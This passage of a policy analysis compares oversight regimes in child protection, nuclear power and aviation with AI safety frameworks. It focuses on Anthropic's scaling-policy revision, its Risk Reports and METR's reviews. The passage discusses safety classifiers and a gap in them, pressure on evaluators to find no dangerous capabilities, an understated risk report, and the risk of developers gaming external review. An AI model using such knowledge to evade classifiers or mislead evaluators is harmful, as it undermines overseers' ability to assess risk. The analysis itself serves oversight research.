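
Berger and colleagues sorted the negative effects of pathogen rules into direct ones, such as expense, lost time and frustration, and indirect ones, such as researchers moving to unregulated topics or institutions giving up the work. They spoke to too few people to estimate how common these effects were. They also found little or no numerical data on the indirect effects, more than 15 years after the main laws.

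An AI developer can avoid this gap by starting its records before its first audit. For companies that face Illinois audits from January 2028, the last full year before audits is 2027, though it will be an imperfect baseline because staff will already be preparing. The table lists measures that a developer could record before and after audits begin.

| Part of capacity | What to record | Main source of bias |
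|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours that each tester spends on audit work, and the purpose of each task | Staff fill in timesheets from memory, and those who dislike the audit may label ordinary testing as audit work |
| Time | Days of testing between the end of training and release | More capable models may need longer tests anyway |
| Skilled staff | Resignations by role and experience, and where people went | A rival's hiring spree can look like an effect of the audit |
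| Knowledge | Whether a newcomer can rerun last year's test and get the same result | Managers may choose an easy test or an unusually good newcomer |
| Freedom to use judgement | Departures from the test plan, and strange results that staff followed up | Staff may log more of both once an auditor reads the log |
| Honest internal information | Share of all known faults that staff reported themselves | A new auditor finds faults that no outsider had looked for, which lowers the share |
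| Overall quality of testing | Share of deliberately planted faults that the team finds and reports | Staff may recognise planted faults, which may also be easier to find than real ones |

Berger and colleagues advise that a developer counting hours should include the time spent showing that a rule does not apply, the time that people who do no compliance work spend waiting for those who do, and the time spent on tests run only to satisfy an auditor. Leaving these out would understate the time the audit took.

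The share of faults that staff report themselves can fall because outsiders search harder, even if staff are just as candid. Suppose that staff report 40 faults in the year before audits begin and outsiders find 10 more, so that staff account for 80%. If staff report 40 again the next year but an auditor who searches much harder finds 30, the share falls to 57%. A developer could reduce this bias by having the same outside reviewers examine a random sample of tests every year, for the same number of hours, and by leaving the auditor's findings out of the calculation.

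Resignations are hard to interpret in a small team. If each of twelve testers has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, three or more will leave in about one year in nine by chance alone. A developer would therefore need several years of data, or would have to pool its figures with other developers'. Exit interviews can help explain a departure, but people who want a good reference may blame the paperwork rather than their manager.

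Planting faults comes closest to measuring how well a testing team finds and reports problems. For example, someone outside the team could secretly break the filter that selects a model's answers for scoring, then check whether anyone notices and whether the report reaches the director. Repeating this before and after an audit would test the team's skill and candour together. The faults would have to be equally hard to find both times, and the person who planted them would have to remove them before anyone relied on the results.

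Technology will change during the comparison too. If better software halves the time needed to run a test, total hours could fall even while the audit adds work. Recording audit hours separately helps, but those hours could also fall because the same software may write the audit documents. Comparing audited teams with unaudited teams in the same company would help more, provided that managers don't move staff or work between the two groups.

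The people collecting the data may also want a particular answer. A developer that opposes audits would benefit from high counts of lost hours, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract from low ones. If the two sides agreed on definitions before the first audit and gave the raw records to a researcher whom neither pays, it would be harder for either to choose the measure that suits it.

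## Case histories from child protection, nuclear power and aviation

Measures such as audit hours and resignations can show that an organisation changed, but they seldom show how the change happened. Official inquiries are better at this because investigators read the files and question the people who were there. But governments mostly order inquiries after a disaster, so inquiries can't show how often oversight does harm. Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. English child protection, American nuclear power and American aviation have each had several inquiries. In all three, officials later tried to make oversight less about rules and more about learning from mistakes.

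### Targets and blame in English child protection

In June 2010 the British government asked Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy and former social worker, to review child protection in England. Earlier reforms had been well meant, but inquiries into children's deaths kept finding the same problems. Munro (2011) concluded in *The Munro Review of Child Protection* that the reforms had contributed to these problems by leading social workers to put procedures and records ahead of time with children.

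Her explanation begins with the inquiries into children's deaths, which usually blamed somebody's mistake and recommended a new rule to prevent it happening again. Managers and inspectors then checked that staff followed the rule. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but by 2010 the main national guidance was 55 times as long as it had been in 1974.

In the review's first report, Munro explained that the government had introduced deadlines for assessing families because some cases were being delayed while children might be in danger. A performance indicator recorded whether councils met the deadlines, and inspections added to the pressure to meet them. Staff focused so much on finishing on time that they paid too little attention to the quality of the assessment, as the multitask model predicts when overseers measure only part of a job. Many councils also gave a family's initial and in-depth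 assessments to different social workers, and the second worker often started again from the beginning. Some professionals felt that they had to complete a form before a child could get help, even when the need was obvious.

Following procedure also protected managers. A manager can make sure every form is complete, but nobody can be sure a parent will never hurt a child. If everyone agrees that good practice means following procedures, the organisation has a defence whatever happens to the child. Fear of missing a case also led other professionals to refer more families. Referrals to children's social care rose by 11% in one year, to 607,000 in 2009–10, but only 6% led to a formal protection plan. The widely reported death of a toddler, Peter Connelly, probably explains part of the rise, and many of the families whose referrals did not lead to a plan did need some kind of help.

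Ofsted, the national inspectorate, told inspectors in its published guidance to look at the quality of assessments, but frontline staff still experienced inspections as checks on process. Munro points out that people respond to how they believe inspectors judge them, as well as to how inspectors actually judge them. An AI auditor with sensible criteria could therefore still cause box-ticking if the developer's managers guessed wrongly about what the auditor wanted.

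Munro also described a vicious circle, which she worked out with David Lane, a specialist in modelling complex systems. Too many rules make the job less satisfying, so more social workers fall sick or resign. Those who remain have larger caseloads and less time for each family. Their work suffers, which makes the job even less satisfying. Many councils were struggling to recruit, and the least experienced staff were increasingly doing the hardest work. This fits the prediction that penalty-focused oversight drives skilled people away. But Munro and Lane didn't estimate the size of each effect, only its direction, so their analysis can't show whether the rules mattered more than low status or hostile newspapers.

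Much of Munro's evidence came from people who chose to give it. She received more than 450 submissions by the time of the first report, and a later survey brought about 550 responses. She had no comparison group of councils without targets. But her account is more convincing than an ordinary staff complaint because it did not come only from staff. Children said they wanted more time with a social worker who stayed with them, and Ofsted's own review of serious cases found that professionals had not seen the children often enough.

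### What changed after the Munro review

Munro made 15 recommendations. She wanted the government to drop the assessment deadlines and cut its guidance down to essential rules and principles. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, so that nobody spent weeks preparing for them, and would ask whether children had received effective help. People reviewing deaths would treat human error as the start of the investigation and ask why the mistake had made sense to the person who made it.

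She kept the procedures for agencies working together, because a police officer and a nurse who have never met need to know what to expect from each other. She also warned ministers against adopting only the easy reforms, because removing rules without improving skills and feedback would not produce better work.

The government let eight councils try more flexible assessments in 2011. In Islington, social workers had to visit the child within 10 days instead of completing an initial assessment in that time, and a manager reviewed progress at 45 days, according to Community Care, a magazine for social workers. The Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre (2012) evaluated the trials for the government. Community Care reported its main findings, which were that social workers welcomed the change and visited families more, but that the new freedom might encourage delays. This is roughly what one would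 expect if the deadlines had been solving a real problem but doing more harm than good. The first councils to take part had asked for exemptions, so they may have been better prepared than most.

Later progress was mixed. A year after the review, an official progress report listed in Iriss' *Munro* concluded that reform was going in the right direction but too slowly. A follow-up study, *The impact of more flexible assessment practices*, notes that the trial findings helped to inform new national guidance in 2013. By 2024 the guidance was less than half its former length, families had a single assessment, and inspections were unannounced, according to Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review*. But in a survey published in 2022, children's social workers still reported spending 59% of their working time on case paperwork.

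In that 2024 interview, Munro said she had underestimated how "paralysing" it could be to move away from compliance. A council's director was likely to lose their job after a bad Ofsted judgment, so directors kept considering how inspectors would judge them. Social workers also had reason to stick to procedures. After a child's death, a list of completed procedures proves that the social worker did what was required, whereas a careful judgement looks wrong simply because the child died. The government had removed some of the rules but left the personal penalty (F in the earlier example of the engineer and the optional test) almost unchanged.

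However, this was not a clean test of Munro's ideas, because her report coincided with deep cuts in public spending. The government also adopted her reforms selectively, rejecting her proposed duty on councils to offer families early help. Munro did see real improvement by 2024, including a growing number of outstanding councils and an inspectorate better at judging the quality of practice.

### Three Mile Island

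On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

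The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the volume of regulations tended to focus the industry on meeting them, at the expense of safety as a whole. In one example, reported in Time's *Energy*, the commission found that the company's operator training programme met Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) standards, but that those standards were "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident. An audit of compliance with those standards would therefore have passed the programme.

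The President's Commission also found that the NRC was too lenient, so this is not a case against strict regulation. A regulator can evidently have extensive rules and still be lenient about the things that matter most. The NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not put safety first, and one of its commissioners thought it was still trying to nurture a growing industry. When a safety problem affected several plants, the agency could label it "generic" and license a plant without resolving it.

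The industry had also failed to share what it knew. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made the same mistake but recovered in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote internal warnings that never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Stricter checks on whether Three Mile Island followed its existing procedures would not have given its operators this information.

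### Peer review and risk-based oversight of nuclear plants

The nuclear industry responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere, and grades the plant. The companies keep the team's reports confidential, which makes it easier for staff to speak freely.

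A poor grade can still raise a plant's insurance costs, and INPO tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. The companies also have a strong reason to press one another. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that after Three Mile Island they all understood that another serious accident could ruin the whole industry. AI developers may have a similar common interest, but they compete for customers and staff far more directly than electricity companies did in the 1980s, when most had local monopolies.

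Peer review was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner had not made the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board condemning the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO depends on having the NRC in the background.

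The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed how it oversees nuclear plants in April 2000. Its inspectors had previously cited violations and given each plant periodic grades that the industry considered subjective. Under the new Reactor Oversight Process, they rate most findings by how much the fault raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour of finding | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
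|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The plant usually corrects a green finding through its own repair system, without a fine. More serious findings, or several at once, bring more inspections and can eventually lead to a shutdown. The NRC still uses its older penalties for deliberate violations and for conduct that obstructs its work, such as giving it false information. Under this system, a missing signature no longer counts as much as a broken emergency pump, which avoids the main flaw in Chile's audits. But the method needs a reasonable estimate of how each fault affects the chance of an accident. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building such estimates, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

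In 1980, American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. The share reached about 85% in 1999 and about 90% by 2002. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Most of this improvement came before the Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000, so the process can't have caused it.

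INPO is a more plausible cause and probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from it. Every plant joined at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group, and there are several rival explanations. The NRC also became stricter after 1979, as described in *After Three Mile Island*, The Nation's critical history of the industry. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s, many states let plant owners sell electricity at market prices, so owners profited directly from keeping their reactors running. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) associated this change and the mergers that followed with a 10% increase in output.

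High output can also be a misleading sign of safety. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the valve problem in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The plant had been running well, and its NRC performance indicators were all green. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of December, but the agency accepted the company's request to wait until February. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Risk ratings had not helped because the NRC could rate only the faults it knew about.

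### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation also learned from a failure to share a warning between airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

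The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will waive the penalty for a person who sent NASA a report within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

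Protected reporting differs from simple leniency because it works partly through the penalties that remain for those who don't use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot accidentally enters restricted airspace, the FAA has a 10% chance of finding out, and the penalty is a 60-day suspension. A pilot who stays silent faces an expected suspension of 6 days. Confessing to the FAA without any protection would bring the full 60 days, so the pilot would stay silent if that were the only way to report. Reporting to NASA takes only the time needed to fill in the form and removes the expected loss of 6 days, so the pilot reports. But if the FAA stopped suspending anyone, a pilot who cared only about the licence would have no reason to report.

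Airlines later added schemes of their own. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes partnerships in which the FAA, an airline and often a union encourage employees to report safety problems. In another programme, airlines monitor known risks, check whether remedies are working and look for new hazards. Fatal accidents became much rarer over these decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to tell how much reporting contributed. Counting reports does not help, because a rise may only mean that more people trust the scheme.

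### The FAA's move from penalties to correction

In 2015 the FAA applied similar thinking to its own inspections. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a review of the new policy by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, explains that inspectors previously had to work through eight criteria and a risk rating before they could deal with a violation informally. Under the new Compliance Program, they can respond with counselling, training or a change in procedures if the person or company is willing and able to comply. FAA staff must still refer a case for legal action if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, or if the violator did not complete an agreed correction.

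The seven FAA offices that took enforcement actions closed about 9,100 of them in 2012 and 2,700 in 2019, a drop of 71%. Most of the drop was in warning letters and similar administrative actions, while legal actions fell only slightly. The typical fine stayed between $5,000 and $6,000, and the typical licence suspension rose from 60 days to 90. On paper, then, the FAA was punishing far fewer minor faults without becoming much softer on serious ones.

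In interviews with GAO, officials in five of seven FAA field offices thought that compliance had improved, and eight of 13 industry groups and unions thought the policy was working. One airline reported that its mechanics had repeatedly installed the wrong parts. An FAA team traced part of the problem to an overcomplicated parts catalogue, and the airline then reported fewer such mistakes. A fine would probably not have uncovered the cause. But companies have a reason to like a policy under which they pay fewer fines, and the evidence that this airline improved came from its own reports.

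The FAA had not evaluated the policy as a whole and had no plans to do so. Three of its eight offices had begun their own evaluations, two intended to start later, and three did not intend to do one. Officials in one of those three said nobody had told them to do one, and officials in another said they already understood the benefits.

GAO closed its recommendation for an evaluation after the FAA showed in May 2025 that it had completed annual assessments for four years. These are internal reviews of whether the programme is meeting its goals, such as whether violators correct their faults. They have no comparison group, so they can't show whether flying is safer than it would have been under the old policy.

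No one knew how well the old policy had worked, either. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) examined nearly 200,000 enforcement actions from 1993 to 2003 and found that the FAA had never evaluated whether they deterred violations. The old policy was also less strict than it sounds. The FAA closed 53% of these cases with administrative actions such as warning notices and only 28% with legal sanctions, and its lawyers cut the proposed fines from about $334 million to $162 million. The 2015 change therefore replaced one untested approach with another, leaving its supporters and critics without a reliable baseline.

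The strongest evidence against the new policy comes from individual airlines. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigated Allegiant Air, whose older jets had 36 in-flight engine shutdowns. In August 2015, an Allegiant pilot almost lost control when the aircraft began to lift off too early, but aborted the takeoff. A maintenance contractor had left out a small pin that secured a critical flight control part, putting some 30,000 passengers at risk, according to a news report by David Shepardson. FAA inspectors proposed a 30-day suspension for the contractor, but regional officials reduced this to a compliance action.

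The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Needs To Improve Its Oversight To Address Maintenance Issues Impacting Safety* (2019) criticised the FAA's guidance for not telling inspectors to consider the severity of outcomes. The FAA held that the greatest danger comes from an operator who is unwilling or unable to comply, rather than from any particular event. This view has some merit, since punishing people for bad luck encourages defensive behaviour. Munro likewise recommended judging decisions by how well people made them rather than by how they turned out. But severity can refer to what could easily have happened as well as to what did. Nobody was hurt in the Allegiant incident, but a missing pin could have killed everyone on board, and an inspector can take that danger into account without punishing anyone for bad luck.

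### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual.

The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft on its behalf. The crashes are evidence of what can happen when a regulator relies on a company for the facts. They are not direct evidence against the 2015 change, because this delegation is a separate policy from the Compliance Program, and GAO left it out of its 2020 review. The FAA understandably delegated the work because Boeing had far more engineers who understood its aircraft. American states and the European Union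 are in much the same position with AI developers.

Investigators for the House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that the FAA had not received information at several points. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

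Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that the FAA officials who decided on pilot training understood the change. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. A strict regulator who worked only from Boeing's documents might also have missed the change, and an outside engineer who tested the system independently would have had a better chance of catching it.

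The FAA was slow to act even when it had evidence of the risk. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency told pilots how to respond to a failure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and made it an offence for managers to interfere with the employees who do it.

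### Correction and leniency

In all three fields, overseers who held back penalties did best when they could find out for themselves what was happening. INPO's reviewers watch operators at work, and NASA receives reports directly from individual pilots, whose employers cannot edit them. The FAA depended on Boeing's own account of MCAS, and the NRC believed what Davis-Besse's owner told it about the reactor lid. The same weakness appears in a later Department of Transportation OIG report on SkyWest Airlines, where delays in getting the airline's data helped leave a maintenance problem unresolved for more than four years.

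Someone also has to check that companies correct their faults. The FAA's rules called for tougher action against companies that did not. But GAO notes that Allegiant's maintenance contractor went 20 months without completing required inspections despite compliance actions from FAA inspectors, and the agency still took no enforcement action. At SkyWest, inspectors did not always notice that a fault had occurred before. An overseer who treats each repeated fault as a new one will keep offering advice rather than take tougher action. Peach Bottom's owner also ignored its peers' advice for years, but the NRC eventually shut the plant down.

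Protection also worked better when given to people who disclosed mistakes than to companies that failed to correct them. Pilots gain protection by reporting their mistakes to NASA. Boeing's arrangement was nearly the reverse, because the company faced light scrutiny while the employees who were supposed to alert the FAA feared for their jobs. If a state fined AI developers less but left their engineers just as afraid to report a failed test, it would be copying Boeing's arrangement.

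## What AI developers' own experience shows

No AI developer has yet gone through one of the mandatory audits that begin in 2028, but several have spent years trying to follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 the company dropped the policy's most demanding commitment, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, explained at length what working under the old version had been like. His is the fullest insider account so far of how strict safety rules affect an AI developer. But it is only indirect evidence about outside audits that can end in a fine, because Anthropic set these rules itself and the threatened consequence of falling short was a pause in its own work.

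### Why Anthropic replaced its thresholds

The old policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough in a dangerous field, such as the biology needed to make a weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready. An escape clause let the company relax the safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protection.

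The thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic had written the rule itself and still couldn't tell whether it applied yet. An outside auditor would have had the same trouble, and if a wrong guess had carried a penalty, staff would have faced serious uncertainty about compliance.

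Anthropic also argued that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models, and that pausing while others carried on could give less responsible companies the lead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the promise to pause with a public list of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models, including some that only its own staff use.

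### Gains, diversions and pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear gain. Anthropic built filters, called classifiers, that block attempts to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and he believes the company would not have made them as robust without something very like the policy. Much of the work was coordinating people, many of whom had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live systems and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that served the models had to run the same filters. A public commitment backed by the leadership gave the staff responsible for the policy a reason to insist that others do this work.

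This is some of the first testimony that a formal rule can give safety staff leverage inside an AI company. The leverage came from a promise that would have been embarrassing to break, though breaking it carried no legal penalty. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether protection against this one kind of misuse deserved all the effort it received.

The policy also helped with record-keeping. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed its safeguards met its own standard. Collecting the information in one place gave staff a much better idea of where the weaknesses were. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

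The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build security capacity faster and to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. One measure limited how quickly data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks the extra capacity was good but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, the work named in the policy crowded out other work that may have been just as valuable, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

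He also warns that rules requiring a lot of work for a modest safety benefit can divert the most safety-minded employees from their real priorities and lead people to follow only the letter of rules they consider unreasonable. He presents these mainly as risks of overreaching. He doesn't say how many hours were lost or name a project that suffered, so his warnings carry about as much weight as a sensible manager's opinion.

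If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure in risk assessment to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He reports a strong temptation to be less than candid, but he doesn't think the company actually made an unreasonable judgement.

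An illustrative calculation can help judge whether removing the threat of a pause was a good response. Let h be the chance that a company's model is declared to have crossed a threshold when it has, and let B be the reduction in risk that follows from the declaration. The threshold is then worth h·B.

| Who judges, and what follows a crossing | h | B | h·B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company judges, and must pause | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
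| The company judges, and must publish a report and goals | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 |
| An outside evaluator judges, and the company must pause | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |

On these numbers, the promise to pause is worth more than the report, even though the company admits a crossing only one time in five. But suppose rivals would overtake a company that paused, so that a pause reduced the risk by 10 instead of 100. The promise would then be worth only 2 if the company judged itself and 7 if an outside evaluator did, and the report would be worth more than either. Anthropic's case for the change therefore depends more on its claim about rivals than on its claim about honesty.

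Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The classifiers were difficult to build, but staff could see how to do it. Protecting the company's weights against the best-resourced governments looked impossible in the time available, so staff had to choose between approaches that were unlikely to work and ordinary improvements that would not meet the standard. Similarly, the penalty in the earlier example improved the engineer's work only because reasonable care could prevent a fault.

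### An interested witness

Karnofsky works for Anthropic, is married to its president and had argued for the change for a year. The evidence he gives would look much the same if the company had simply wanted to drop promises that were about to become burdensome. He says the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Williams and Freund note that the new policy also removed a nearer threshold, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that when it reached that threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

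Critics object most to how Anthropic had previously described the policy. One of them, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company in advance. Karnofsky answers that he always expected large revisions and has seen few specific examples of people who relied on a promise to pause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic did give the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, although they had doubted the company would ever pause.

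In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi relays another critic's objection that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has failed if the company can't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when a pause depends on the answer. The objection accepts Karnofsky's account of the pressure but draws a different conclusion. A company that finds it hard to be honest about a damaging fact has reason to let someone else establish it, as well as to make it less damaging.

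Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic openly dropping the promise, but became more favourable. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They argue that using the escape clause would have encouraged the company to claim that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer the open change, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

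They also credit Anthropic for keeping all its existing safeguards. This is weak evidence against the cynical reading, because Anthropic had already paid to build those safeguards and the promises it dropped were about future ones.

A better test is whether Anthropic has become more forthcoming now that bad news no longer risks triggering a pause. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was initially sceptical of the new reports but changed his mind because the August 2026 edition contained alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. For example, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

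That disclosure supports Karnofsky's prediction, but nobody can know what Anthropic would have published under the old policy. The disclosure also weakens his main success story. The report came out in mid-August, so at least five of the eleven months fell before the policy changed in February. During those months the company had a firm commitment to this type of safeguard and strong internal pressure to meet it, yet nobody found the hole in the safeguard. An outside auditor might have found it sooner by testing the classifiers, but not by only confirming that Anthropic had installed them.

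### One framework for the law and another for the public

Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticisms appear in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. He also says Anthropic was the first company to split its policies this way.

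Developers have an incentive to put ambitious safety goals in voluntary documents rather than in ones the law requires them to follow. Suppose a developer publishes ten such goals and has a 30% chance of missing each one, so it should expect to miss three. It would pay nothing for those misses if the goals were in a voluntary document. If they were in a legally binding one, and each miss brought California's maximum penalty of $1 million, it could expect to pay $3 million and have three public findings against it.

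The split might help the company's work, because staff could aim for difficult goals without fearing that missing one would count as a violation, and the public could still see the goals. But an auditor who checked only the compliance framework would be checking the less demanding of the two documents, and a clean report could easily give outsiders too favourable an impression. This is also only one company's decision, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for it, such as the different wording that each law requires.

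EU regulation may bring back the pressure that Karnofsky wanted to remove. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to proceeding with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company makes that determination itself, and the Commission can now impose fines. A finding that the risk was too high would again have serious consequences for the people making it.

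### Outside review without fines

Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its risk assessments. The main reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. METR can't fine anyone, so its reviews show what scrutiny can achieve through publicity alone.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) addressed the argument in Anthropic's February report that AI automating its research posed little risk of catastrophe. METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. It also cited its own work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys similar to one Anthropic had used. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. Advice alone therefore seems to have been enough to start a correction.

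Between mid-August and late October, METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

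METR then compared these findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

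Six months before the August report, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because it means fear of a pause can't fully explain why the report understated the acceleration. The company was preparing to go public, which might have made it cautious. It may also have made an honest mistake about something hard to measure, since METR's researchers changed their minds several times about what might slow further progress.

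Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The company may have been about to disclose this regardless of METR's review. On the day the review was published, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company would soon report where it stood against its policy and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic may therefore have learned less from the review than outsiders did.

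One detail suggests how an outsider can improve a company's internal information. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A manager who relied on the polls would have greatly overestimated the company's progress.

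### Redaction and dependence on the company

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up.

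The defence is reasonable, because a safety review that included details rivals could use to develop AI faster might increase the danger it was meant to measure. But a company could use the same redactions to hide something embarrassing, and only people who have seen the evidence can tell whether it has. METR chose to publish its report with the redactions rather than withhold it.

The terms of these reviews have varied. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after the company commented but did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review if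 the reviewers choose milder words to avoid a dispute.

METR has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no payment for this work, but the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A reviewer in that position has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never consciously softens a finding. METR warned after an earlier pilot that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

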